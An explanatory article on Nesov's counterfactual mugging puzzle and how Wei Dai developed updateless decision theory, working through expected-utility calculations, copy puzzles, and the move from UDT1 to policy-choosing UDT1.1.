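# Counterfactual mugging and the argument for Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

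## Nesov's coin-toss puzzle and the problems Dai wanted to solve

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. A being that predicts people's choices without error asks you for $100 after a coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the being would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay when asked. Vladimir Nesov posted the puzzle on the online forum LessWrong on 19 March 2009. In August of that year Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on the same forum, used it as the first worked example of a new decision theory, later named updateless decision theory, or UDT. An agent following UDT pays the $100, even though it knows by then that it will get nothing back.

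### The offer and the sum

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines a predictor called Omega, a stock figure in such puzzles, that never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100 (the Asked branch). If it lands heads, Omega works out whether you would have paid on tails and, if so, gives you $10,000 (the Reward branch). You learn of the arrangement only when Omega turns up, explains the rules and tells you that the coin landed tails.

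Paying now looks absurd, since the $100 buys nothing. Before the toss, though, the same choice looks like a bargain:

Paying when asked: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refusing when asked: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

After the toss, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing.

Both calculations follow the rule of maximising expected utility, but they use different probabilities. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, measured here in dollars. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible worlds before it takes any observation into account. Here, each branch has a prior probability of one half. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. After the agent updates on what Omega has said,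 the Asked branch has probability 1.

Agreeing to pay has positive expected value unless the agent has updated to near certainty that it is in the Asked branch. If q is the probability of that branch, the expected value is 10,000(1 − q) − 100q dollars, which is positive until q reaches 100/101. Someone who was 99% sure that the coin had landed tails, and had to decide then, would still gain a dollar on average by agreeing to pay.

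A policy maps every input an agent might receive to an output. In this puzzle, only Omega's request calls for an output, so there are two policies to compare, paying when asked and refusing when asked. Omega decides whether to give the reward based on the policy, so your choice in one branch can matter in the other.

Nesov rules out two easy reasons to pay. He points out that if you had known about the deal in advance, you could have signed a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you keep the $100. On tails you would then be choosing between losing $100 and losing $1,000, which no theory of choice has trouble with. But you learn of the game too late to sign anything. You will also never meet Omega again, so handing over the $100 cannot earn you a reputation that helps you later. A commenter's variant shows how much this second condition matters. A company is selling the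 last two $100 tickets in a $10,000 draw, and your neighbour Bob buys one for you while you are out. The ticket loses, and Bob would like his $100 back. Other commenters readily agreed to pay Bob, but one of them noted that you have to go on living next to him.

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If the coin toss were such an event, another version of you would really receive the $10,000, and paying would be an ordinary sacrifice for someone you might care about. In a postscript to the puzzle, Nesov therefore asks the reader to assume a deterministic coin, which lands the same way in nearly all the branches, and to ignore the rest. The reward is then fully counterfactual, and nobody who matters to you receives it.

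The remaining disagreement is a clash of intuitions, which appeared immediately in the comments. One reader suggested imagining that Omega apologizes to you, saying it would have given you $10,000 but predicted that you would have refused to pay $100. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when asked. Another replied that the coin had already landed on the losing side and that the toss would not be repeated.

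The puzzle had at least one forerunner. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* records that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged in May 2007 about a decision procedure devised by Joshua Von Korff. A commenter on Nesov's post later identified a version of the mugging in Von Korff's work.

### Why three theories say no

In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, the philosopher James Joyce (2009) defines causal decision theory (CDT) as the view that agents should choose acts that causally promote good outcomes, even when performing such an act is a sign of bad outcomes that it does not cause. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), agents should choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected utility given that they perform it.

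Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the two disagree. Omega offers you a closed box and an open box with $1,000 in it. It has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because the contents are already fixed. A follower of EDT takes only the closed box, because people who do so end up with $1 million.

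EDT and CDT both refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) gives the two rules, with *a* for the act and *o* for everything observed so far. An EDT agent maximises E[U | *a*, *o*], and a CDT agent maximises E[U | do(*a*), *o*], where "do" marks the act as an intervention, independent of its usual causes. Both formulas condition on *o*, so once Omega has asked for the money, both give −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. Paying doesn't cause a reward, and it is no longer evidence of one.

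Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who started LessWrong, developed timeless decision theory (TDT). It keeps the causal diagrams of CDT but represents the agent as a computation, whose result can also determine what happens wherever the same or a correlated computation runs, including in Omega's prediction. Yudkowsky (2010) shows in *Timeless Decision Theory* that such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It also cooperates with agents like itself in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But a TDT agent doesn't pay Omega in the mugging, even though its choice determines the prediction, because it still updates on the result of the coin toss. In Newcomb's problem the prediction determines what is in the box in front of the agent, but in the mugging it matters only in the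 Reward branch, which the agent now gives zero probability.

CDT and EDT agents would both agree to pay if they were offered a binding commitment early enough. In the wiki entry's version, Omega scans the agent at some moment and bases its prediction on the scan. A CDT agent will commit before the scan, because its commitment then causes the favourable prediction. After the scan it refuses, even if it doesn't yet know how the coin landed. An EDT agent will commit at any time until it learns the result, on the usual assumption that it regards its choice as strongly correlated with the prediction. The wiki entry also assumes that the agent never considers that it might be the simulated copy in Omega's scan. An agent that gives this possibility some weight can end up paying under either theory.

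This conflict between what an agent would commit to in advance and what it does when the moment comes is called dynamic inconsistency. Behavioural economists observe it in impatient people. A person may value $100 next week as much as $200 the week after, yet much prefer to wait the extra week for the $200 when both dates are a year away. That person's valuation changes as the reward gets closer. The agent facing Omega values money the same way throughout and has only learned something true, so its inconsistency is harder to attribute to weakness of will.

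### Summer 2009

By July 2009 Yudkowsky had written down little of TDT. In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, Yudkowsky (2009) explained that writing it up would take a long series of posts and was not his highest priority, unless someone let him do a PhD on it. One commenter compared the post to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity.

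Yudkowsky reported that the theory did handle Parfit's Hitchhiker. In that problem, a driver who reads faces perfectly will rescue you from the desert only if you will pay $100 on reaching town. A follower of CDT would have no motive to pay once there, so the driver refuses and the follower dies of thirst. Counterfactual mugging was the first problem he listed that the theory could not handle. His version has stakes of $1,000 and $1 million, which gives paying an expected value of $499,500 before the toss. He had no doubt that the agent should pay. An agent that expected many such problems would rewrite itself into one that pays, so he held that paying was the only reflectively consistent choice, meaning the only one that an agent able to modify its own decision procedure would leave in place.

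He lacked an algorithm that produced the answer. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, then carry out that decision even though he did know. But he had no formal way to make a choice in one state of knowledge depend on the choice he would make in another, using probabilities that later evidence had overturned.

The argument from self-modification is strong for an agent that has time to prepare, but weaker for the person in Nesov's story, who had no warning, will never face the problem again, and must decide now.

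The same post listed two other open problems, largely unrelated to the coin toss. The first, which Yudkowsky got from the economist Robin Hanson, concerns ten selfish agents who divide a pie by majority vote. Suppose six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six can then offer the four who were left out half the pie to share, and keep a quarter each for themselves. Any majority can be broken up in the same way, so no division is stable. The second problem is a regress. If I cooperate only if your cooperation depends on mine, and you reason likewise, it is unclear where either of us can start.

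Dai (2009) posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August. He began by saying that there seemed to be little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon, so he would try to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own. Within a week, Yudkowsky (2009) outlined his theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and allowed that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of its remaining problems.

### Dai's route through copies

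Some of Dai's own ideas were years old and came from anthropic reasoning, which concerns what you should infer from the fact that you exist as this observer, at this time and place, when you might have been another. In a comment under Dai (2023), *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he calls anthropic reasoning his "original reason" for starting to think in an updateless direction. Dai (1997), *Re: copying related probability question*, already discussed what probabilities you should assign when you might be copied. He liked the copying case because it is clear who you might turn out to be, namely any of your possible clones.

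A common rule in this area is the self-sampling assumption, on which you reason as if you were a random draw from all observers. Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, attacked it in June of that year with a puzzle about four copies of one person guessing a digit of pi for rewards. A month later Dai (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, boiled it down to two copies, A and B, who choose between options 1 and 2 without knowing which copy they are, and win prizes for the original person:

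| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If A chooses it | a good TV | a worse TV |
| If B chooses it | a stereo | a good TV |

The person likes either TV better than the stereo, but would rather have a TV and a stereo than two TVs. A copy that gives itself even odds of being A or B, and averages the values of the individual prizes, picks option 2, so the household ends up with two TVs. In June Dai had proposed that you should think of yourself as all the copies "simultaneously" and compare the whole bundles your choice brings about, which leads you to pick option 1.

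By July he had taken part of this back. He now thought that the self-sampling assumption was not at fault and that he had forgotten that two people were making decisions that interact. Game theory also gives option 1 once you include that interaction. If you expect the other copy to choose 1, you do strictly worse by choosing 2.

An "Amnesiac" Prisoner's Dilemma put Dai off his own proposal. In it, the players have different interests and have forgotten which of them they are. Each gets a year in prison if both cooperate and five years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets three months and the other player gets ten years. If you consider yourself to be both players, you cooperate, and in 2002 Dai counted that against the proposal.

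Dai (2006) took another approach in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, which describes an ideal decision procedure in five steps. The agent identifies the mathematical structure that corresponds to itself, finds all the larger structures that contain it, decides which of those it cares about, deduces what each option would lead to in each of them, and takes the option whose consequences it prefers overall. The agent never considers how likely it is to be in one structure rather than another. Dai later called this procedure a "proto-UDT", and it predates Nesov's puzzle by three years.

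The following year, the message *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007) used a thought experiment to show what such a procedure does to probabilities. A mad scientist has uploaded your mind to a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 further copies of you. Every copy must then say whether the die landed on 0, and all of them will give the same answer. A correct answer wins financial support for your family.

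The prior probability that the die shows 0 is 10%. Counting observers raises it to 91%, because across ten equally likely worlds, 91 copies should say yes and 9 should say no. Dai would still answer no, because that answer supports his family in nine of the ten worlds. The 91% may describe his situation perfectly well, but "we end up ignoring it, so why bother?"

Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the mailing list, objected that the example is lopsided because the scientist copies you but not your family. The problem would change if the reward were selfish or if your family were copied too. This objection limits what the example can prove, but it does not affect the narrower point that an agent can know the updated probability and still choose well by the prior.

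*List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), by Dai, covers much more than the mugging. It includes Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the question of how to make decisions at all if every possible world exists. It also includes the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a drugged subject wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and has to say how likely heads is. Several other entries concern uncertainty about mathematics and computation. In his 2023 comment, Dai lists the mugging as one of several problems that UDT seemed to solve at once.

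In *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev connects the cases involving copies to the coin toss. He writes that until you learn which of your copies you are, you can act as though you were all of them. In the mugging, your decision likewise affects both the heads world and the tails world, which have equal weight, so you gain overall by paying. But the mugging is a harder case than Dai's mailing-list cases, in which the subject doesn't know which copy he is or how the die fell. Omega's victim knows how the coin landed, and an updateless agent in that position still pays the $100.

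## The mugging as a program: Dai's first version

In August 2009 Dai wrote down an algorithm that uses ordinary arithmetic to decide to pay Omega, even though its input includes the result of the coin toss. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with source code S. Its input X is a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return another string, Y, as its decision. "Run S" doesn't settle which Y to return, because the question is what S should be.

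### What a choice of output changes

Dai compares outputs by asking what would be different if S, given X, returned Y instead of some alternative Z. Most directly, any program that calls S as a subroutine on X would receive Y, which might change the rest of its run. Dai calls these differences computational consequences.

He also describes logical consequences, which can occur even if a program never uses S. The program may contain another routine that always gives the same output as S for the same input, so choosing S's output also determines the routine's. The link can also be partial, as with a routine that returns only the first bit of S's answer. These definitions don't mention time or physical causes, so Omega's prediction can be a consequence of what S returns even if Omega finished it before S runs.

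Dai applies this to the physical world by treating a universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. An agent that doesn't know which universe it lives in has a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on. The complete records of how these programs run are their execution histories, E1, E2, E3 and so on. The agent's preferences are a utility function U over whole lists of histories. If, as in the mugging, what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another, U splits into a weight for each program and a separate utility for that program's history.

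For each possible output, a component that Dai calls the mathematical intuition estimates how all the world programs would run if S returned that output. S then picks the output with the highest expected utility. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the quantity to maximise as

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

E is a list of histories, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run that way if the algorithm returned Y on receiving X. For any X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1. Dai presents the rule as a brute-force search to keep it simple, and expects a practical system to find the best output in some cleverer way.

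The input X appears in M but not in U. The algorithm uses X to identify which of its outputs it is now choosing, but X does not affect how much each world counts. This version is now called UDT1. Its successor, UDT1.1, scores whole policies instead of single outputs.

### Running the mugging

Dai's program for the mugging takes the result of the coin toss as its argument. He swaps Nesov's sides, so heads is now the Asked branch and tails is the Reward branch. The agent starts with $100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S answers "give $100". On tails, it runs a routine named Omega_Predict to work out what S would return if given "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". The agent's goal is to maximise the average of its two final balances, with a weight of one half on each. With a perfect predictor, the balances are:

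| | S pays on "heads" | S refuses on "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (Asked branch) | $0 | $100 |
| Tails (Reward branch) | $10,100 | $100 |
| Average | $5,050 | $100 |

Paying is worth $4,950 more on average than refusing, as it was with Nesov's figures, because the starting balance adds the same $100 to every outcome. But S does this calculation after receiving the input "heads", and it neither has nor needs an earlier commitment.

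Dai leaves the inside of Omega_Predict blank and does not require it to be perfect. He asks only that choosing to pay make a prediction of payment more likely by "a sufficiently large margin". The table's figures fix the margin. Let p be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and r the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Then:

Paying: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000p) = 50 + 5,000p

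Refusing: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000r) = 100 + 5,000r

Paying does better when 5,000(p − r) is more than 50, so p must exceed r by more than one percentage point. If Omega is equally good at recognising payers and refusers, it only needs to be right more than 50.5% of the time.

S's choice depends on the difference between p and r, not on how often Omega is right about people who pay. If Omega predicted that everybody would pay, it would be right about every payer, but S would gain nothing by paying and so would keep its $100.

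The threshold also depends on Dai's assumption that utility is linear in money. His agent hands over everything it has. If its utility were the square root of its balance, p would have to exceed r by about 11 percentage points for it to pay. With logarithmic utility, a balance of zero is infinitely bad, so the agent would refuse no matter how good the predictor was.

UDT1 therefore already pays, although it chooses a single output rather than a policy. The program calls S only on the input "heads", so the best output for that input is also the best policy. The mugging is a reason not to update, but it doesn't favor UDT1.1 over UDT1.

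In the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai credited Nesov with the no-update solution and himself with restating it in a form that was easier to understand. In the same thread, Gary Drescher pointed out a closely related problem in his book *Good and Real*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the large box turns out to be empty. Drescher argues that it is still rational to forfeit the $1,000. He, too, had argued for deciding by the coin's original probabilities.

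### Where updating drops out

Bayesian updating, the standard method, would remove the tails run once S received "heads". Dai's algorithm keeps that run's weight because of which parts of the sum cancel.

When utilities add up across worlds, the value of an output is the sum of each world's weight times the utility of what happens there. If a world never calls S with the input X and contains nothing else that depends on S's answer to X, it adds the same amount to the value of every output, so it doesn't affect which output is best. Dai notes that S can ignore such worlds without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest.

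Suppose the agent gives half its weight to a world where Omega never appears and it has $1 million, and a quarter to each of the two runs of the mugging. Paying is then worth $502,525 and refusing $500,050. The extra world adds $500,000 to both values, and the gap between them halves because the mugging has half its former weight. Paying still wins by the same test of one percentage point.

An agent that updates would remove every world in which it doesn't receive X and scale up the weights of the others. The scaling multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. If nothing in the removed worlds depends on S's answer to X, removing them doesn't change the ranking either, and updating and not updating lead to the same choice.

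In the mugging, the tails run never gives S the input "heads", so an agent that updates on seeing heads would remove it from the sum. But the run contains Omega_Predict, whose result depends on what S returns for "heads". The run therefore fails the second half of Dai's condition for removal and stays in the sum at its full weight of one half.

The cancellation relies on utilities that add up across worlds, but Dai's general rule also allows preferences in which the value of an outcome in one world depends on what happens in another. An agent that wanted at least one world to end with $10,000 in its account would have to know about the worlds it couldn't affect, since one of them might already have the money.

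AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, uses decision trees to show when the ordinary method of updating and then maximising expected utility is safe. It is safe if the player acts only once, or if the player acts several times, forgets nothing, and every branching is either a chance event or the player's own move. It can fail if the player forgets, or if the tree contains "telepathic robots", machines such as Omega that respond to the player's strategy whether or not the player has carried it out yet. AlephNeil's version of UDT chooses whatever maximises unconditional expected utility. He adds that replacing Omega's move with a second move by the player, made with the same information, would not change the decision problem.

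### How Bayesian predictions come back

Dai's second example, an urn with five red and five white balls, shows that an agent that never updates can still learn. Before each draw, S receives the list of colours drawn so far and returns a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up, and it aims to maximize its average total score over all 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders of drawing.

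The first two balls are red in 806,400 of the possible orders, and the program calls S for a prediction after two reds only in those orders. The other 2,822,400 orders add the same amount to the average whatever S returns here, so they don't affect which prediction is best. The third ball is red in 302,400 of the 806,400 orders and white in 504,000. The prediction with the best average score is therefore 302,400/806,400, or 3/8. A Bayesian would give the same answer, because three of the eight balls left in the urn are red.

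Dai prints a sample run in which the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The first four predictions are 0.5, 0.444, 0.375 and 0.429, each the share of red among the remaining balls. The final score is about −7.98, the base-2 logarithm of 1/252. There are 252 equally likely colour sequences, and a correct predictor gets the same score on every one.

One commenter asked what happens when an observation makes some worlds more likely than others without ruling any out. Dai put off answering because he was working on a new formulation, but his method of counting runs suggests an answer. We can add a second urn with eight red balls and two white, and give each urn a weight of one half. The first two balls drawn are red in 20 of every 90 runs with the first urn and in 56 of every 90 with the second. The second urn therefore has 2.8 times as much influence on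 what S should say next, which is the ratio Bayes' rule gives. The urns' weights stay the same, and the evidence matters because S receives this input in more of the second urn's runs.

Dai's algorithm doesn't always match familiar ways of reasoning, and Yudkowsky gave an example in the comments. If a coin lands tails, you wake in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake in green ones. You wake and see red. On the self-sampling assumption, you should be almost certain of tails, because after heads a random copy would almost surely have seen green. Dai's algorithm acts as if the odds were even, since each result of the toss leads to exactly one call with the input "red".

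Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite", but he thought that people might have to accept it because Dai had found a simple algorithm that gave the reflectively consistent answer to the mugging.

### The creator's lookup table

In the same thread, Dai offered a separate argument for paying. It grew out of a contest he had imagined, in which two people each design an AI. Each AI first faces problems such as the mugging alone, then the two play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with their source code hidden. Dai expected each designer to want an AI that defected in that game, even if that meant adding an exception to its decision theory. He disliked exceptions, so he looked for an algorithm that would never need one.

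Dai's answer was that S should do what its creator would want. With unlimited time and computing power, the creator could have written a lookup table with the best output for every input S might receive. Given an input X, S works out what the entry for X would have been and returns it. In the mugging, that entry is "give $100", because paying had the higher expected utility for the creator when S was written.

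The proposal gives a natural reason for not updating, because the creator fills in the table before any input arrives and so has to weigh both results of the toss. Another commenter then tested the proposal by supposing that Omega had started its game before the creator began to write. Dai at first saw no difficulty, since a creator who knew nothing of the game would still think heads and tails equally likely, so S would pay.

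The commenter's case was harder than that, because Omega had also made its prediction before S was written. A creator who follows CDT is then in the same position as the CDT agent after Omega's scan. If s is the creator's probability that Omega predicted payment, the entry "give $100" is worth 50 + 5,000s and "refuse" is worth 100 + 5,000s, so refusing is $50 better whatever s is. In the notation used earlier, p equals r. Dai agreed that S would not pay in this case.

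In the same thread Yudkowsky described a CDT agent that rewrites itself at nine o'clock on a Tuesday. The new version uses TDT for problems that depend on its decisions after that moment and CDT for problems that depend on earlier ones. He thought that anyone with a little sense would drop the cutoff and use TDT throughout, but a pure CDT agent has no reason to. Dai conjectured that the lookup-table design matches TDT if its creator followed TDT, and that it is still reflectively consistent if the creator followed CDT.

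So the lookup table explains only why S should ignore the news about the coin. Even a CDT creator would tell S to pay if they wrote the table before Omega's prediction. UDT1 also treats a prediction already made as depending on S's choice, so it pays no matter when Omega made the prediction. The reason for treating the prediction that way has to come from Dai's account of logical consequences.

Another participant objected that the creator of an AI runs on a brain, not a decision theory. Dai replied that one AI might create another, and that a procedure could approximate a human creator with a mixture of decision theories. He added that he was exploring the implications of an idea, not claiming it was good AI design.

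### What the algorithm takes for granted

The mathematical intuition must supply p and r, but Dai gives no method for finding them. He writes that how to reason about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out is an open problem. He also calls the use of expected utility under this kind of uncertainty a temporary placeholder. McAllister notes that the formal definition does not specify how much of the world programs' code the intuition has access to.

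The gap matters because S can't run the predictor to see what it does. Omega_Predict may have to simulate S, which would then run Omega_Predict again, and so on without end. One commenter proposed that the world program instead consult an oracle guaranteed to return the agent's future output. The agent replaces the oracle with each of its options in turn, runs the world program each time, and takes the option with the best result. An agent using this method avoids the regress and takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

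Dai answered that turning the problem into that form might be most of the work. An AI that met Omega in real life would first have to recognise that some part of the world was acting as an oracle. He accepted that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can always determine what other programs will do. An AI would need methods that are sometimes wrong and a way to handle the uncertainty.

Whether S pays depends on this missing mathematical intuition. If that intuition held Omega's prediction fixed, as a follower of CDT would, p and r would be equal. S would then refuse to pay, even though it had not updated on the coin.

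Dai does not derive the weights on worlds either. In the mugging they come from a fair coin, but for a general theory he suggests starting from the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists physically. An agent would then need preferences over all of mathematics. When a commenter asked why he was making the problem harder before settling the simple cases, Dai replied that he wanted people to see how much work was left. He also leaves open how to translate human preferences into this form.

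The premise closest to the original dispute is that the agent cares about both runs. After receiving "heads", S still counts the balance in the tails run, although the input shows that the coin didn't land tails. Dai doesn't argue that it should. He writes the two weights of one half into the agent's goal, and U cannot express a preference about whichever world turns out to be actual. Someone who cares only about the money in the actual world can accept every step of the calculation and still reject the goal. If the tails run has a weight of zero, the same algorithm keeps its $100.

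## Two numbered copies: why Dai moved to choosing policies

The mugging involves only one decision on one input, so it can't show whether an agent that decides separately for each input will make decisions that work well together. Dai had assumed they would, but in February 2010 he reported an apparent counterexample in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

When Dai solved sample problems, he had often described UDT1 as finding the best function from inputs to outputs and then returning that function's value for the input it received. But the algorithm he had written down searches only for the best output for that one input. He had assumed that the outputs chosen separately for each input would together make up the best function, because UDT1 takes into account logical correlations between different runs of itself.

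### Four policies and a tie

In Dai's example, which the later forum post *Functional Side Effects* quotes in full, Omega says that you have just been copied and that each copy has a different number, 1 or 2. Yours is 1. Each copy chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. If the choices differ, each copy gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything. There are four policies:

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Total for both copies |
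|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

In Dai's 2002 puzzle about the televisions and the stereo, neither copy knew which one it was, so they couldn't deliberately choose differently. Here they can, because each copy knows its number.

A copy running UDT1 on the input "1" has to estimate what would follow if S returned A. That depends on what S returns for "2", and any reason for S to return A in one case seems to be just as good a reason in the other. Let d be the probability that the two answers differ. If nothing in the problem favours either letter, d is the same whether this copy answers A or B, so both options have an expected total of 20d dollars and UDT1 faces a tie whatever d is. If it settles ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and get nothing. If each copy tossed its own coin instead, the expected total would be $10, half of the $20 available.

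Updating doesn't cause this failure. Both copies exist in the same world, so learning that your number is 1 doesn't rule out any world you might have cared about.

### Setting the input aside

Dai's revised algorithm, UDT1.1, puts the input aside before it deliberates. It goes through every input-output mapping it could implement, estimates how the world programs would run under each, and picks the best. Only then does it look up the output for the input it received. In McAllister's notation, the two rules are:

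UDT1: EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E). Return the output Y with the highest value.

UDT1.1: EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E). Find the mapping f* with the highest value, then return f*(X).

Here f is a complete policy, and M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as in E if the algorithm implemented f. The sum no longer includes the input X, which the agent uses only to look up its answer. An agent that remembers f* never has to calculate another expected utility.

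Both numbered copies now do the same calculation. They find two policies tied at $20, and an alphabetical rule selects the one that answers A to "1" and B to "2". Copy 1 therefore answers A, copy 2 answers B, and they collect the money. They need to share the tie-break rule because if each copy tossed its own coin to choose between the two policies, they would pick different policies half the time and give the same answer.

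*A short note on UDT* explains the point of UDT1.1 in terms of the agent's model of the world. If that model is built on one observation and excludes others the agent might have made, it may leave out what the agent needs to coordinate with its other versions.

### Could UDT1 have managed?

In a later forum discussion, Nesov suggested that Dai was wrong to assume symmetry, because the inputs "1" and "2" are different and details of how the agent is built could skew its estimates. Dai replied that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two cases differently, and he saw nothing in UDT1 that did.

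McAllister then offered a mathematical intuition under which UDT1 succeeds. It is certain of the following:

| | If this copy answers A | If this copy answers B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 expects | A and B, worth $20 | B and B, worth $0 |
| Copy 2 expects | A and A, worth $0 | A and B, worth $20 |

Copy 1 answers A, copy 2 answers B, and both expectations come true. One version of McAllister's comment mistakenly has M(2, A, H) instead of M(2, A, E). H is the history in which both copies answer B, which can't happen if copy 2 answers A. E is the history in which both answer A. Both histories are worth nothing, so the mistake doesn't change the result.

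Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had started from the right answer and chosen an intuition to fit it. The same method, he said, could produce an agent that takes the worst option in any problem. McAllister answered that the example was meant only to prove that a successful UDT1 agent exists, and then tried to derive one without assuming the answer. He required the intuition to assign a single, certain result to each output, and the correct result to the output the agent actually gives. For any other output, the result had to be what would happen if someone forced that one run to give it and left everything else alone. Only two intuitions meet these conditions, one for each of the $20 policies.

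Nesov objected that the agent should be unsure, since the tests leave two candidates and it has no way to infer which is right. He also thought of mathematical intuition as a general procedure for examining world programs, so nobody can choose its conclusions for a particular game. McAllister conceded that the tests might fail in other cases, and that the one about forced outputs probably needed a much subtler replacement.

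A variant from another discussion shows where McAllister's tests fall short. Suppose that A from copy 1 and B from copy 2 pays $15 each, while the reverse still pays $10 each. Both copies now prefer the first outcome, so the tie is gone. The tests still allow an intuition that leads to the reverse, because if only one copy changed its answer, the total would drop from $20 to nothing. An agent could therefore pass every test and get $20 when $30 was available. UDT1.1 compares the totals and picks the $30 policy.

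The contributor who proposed the variant held that UDT1 can't solve it, but had in mind a strict version of UDT1 that acts only on what it can prove. That version gets stuck because copy 1's answer doesn't by itself imply any particular payout. An agent that uses probabilities may do better. Suppose that, whichever option it considers, it assigns the same positive probability d to the two copies giving different answers. Copy 1 then values A at 30d and B at 20d, while copy 2 values A at 20d and B at 30d, so copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they win the $30. If the agent is sure that the answers will match, every option is worth nothing and the options tie again.

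So UDT1 doesn't have to fail, but whether it succeeds depends on the part of the algorithm that nobody has specified. UDT1.1 relies on that part much less here, because a policy already fixes both copies' answers and the payout follows from them.

### Copies that want different things

Dai described his fix, UDT1.1, as straightforward when all agents already have the same source code and preferences. *Functional Side Effects* treats that restriction as a reason to prefer UDT1. Under UDT1.1, copy 1 acts as though it fully controlled copy 2's answer. That assumption is reasonable in Dai's example, but not if the copies have different utility functions.

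Commenters on the post then discussed whether an agent that has already seen its number can still choose a policy as if it hadn't. One compared the input to a note that the agent stores and reads only after choosing a policy. The commenter added that if reading the note would change the agent's preferences, the agent has even more reason to decide first, since its later self might work against what it wants now.

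The post's author replied with another game, in which copy 1 dies if the letters match and copy 2 dies if they don't. If he learned that he was copy 1, he said, he would choose at random so that copy 2 couldn't exploit him. The two eventually agreed that "the input" should mean only what the agent has not yet processed. Information it has already processed is part of its source code and may have changed its probabilities or goals. This definition makes UDT1.1 consistent, but it leaves open how much information an agent created partway through a scenario should treat as already processed.

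Dai described a milder conflict that he could not solve. Two agents, identical except in their preferences, each choose C or D. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. Otherwise, the one who chose D gets 5 and the one who chose C gets 4. They need to choose differently, as the numbered copies do, but each would rather be the one who chooses D. No single utility function ranks the policies for both agents, so UDT1.1 has nothing to maximise for the pair.

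### The mugging again

UDT1.1 pays in the mugging, as UDT1 does, because a policy there specifies only the answer to "heads". If Dai's program also called S on "tails" and ignored the answer, there would be four policies, two worth $5,050 and two worth $100, and the agent would still pay.

An agent can choose among policies while still updating on what it sees. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) examine this combination in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. Their diagrams have one node for the agent's decision and another for the decision rule that produces it, which lets a predictor respond to the rule. They find that selecting a rule while conditioning on the observation "will not have the desired effect".

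Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but the reasoning also applies to the mugging. Once the agent conditions on heads, the policy of paying leaves it with $0 and the policy of refusing with $100, so it refuses, as a TDT agent does.

Dai's two problems therefore test different features of an agent:

| Agent | Mugging | Numbered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Picks an output, updates | Refuses | Can fail |
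| Picks an output, doesn't update (UDT1) | Pays | Can fail |
| Picks a policy, updates | Refuses | Wins $20 |
| Picks a policy, doesn't update (UDT1.1) | Pays | Wins $20 |

The table assumes that the agent accounts for logical consequences and that copies choosing policies break ties the same way. The updating agent in the third row wins the $20 because both copies remain in its world after it learns its number.

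MacDermott and colleagues go further and hold that acting as you would have committed to act requires both choosing a rule and ceasing to condition on observations. UDT1 is consistent with this even though it pays while picking only a single output. That output is S's answer to "heads" wherever the answer matters, including inside Omega's prediction, so picking it amounts to filling in the policy's only entry. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed, also picks only the output for the current observation in its original presentation. MacDermott and colleagues warn against mistaking this for updating, and for simplicity they treat the theory as choosing the whole rule.

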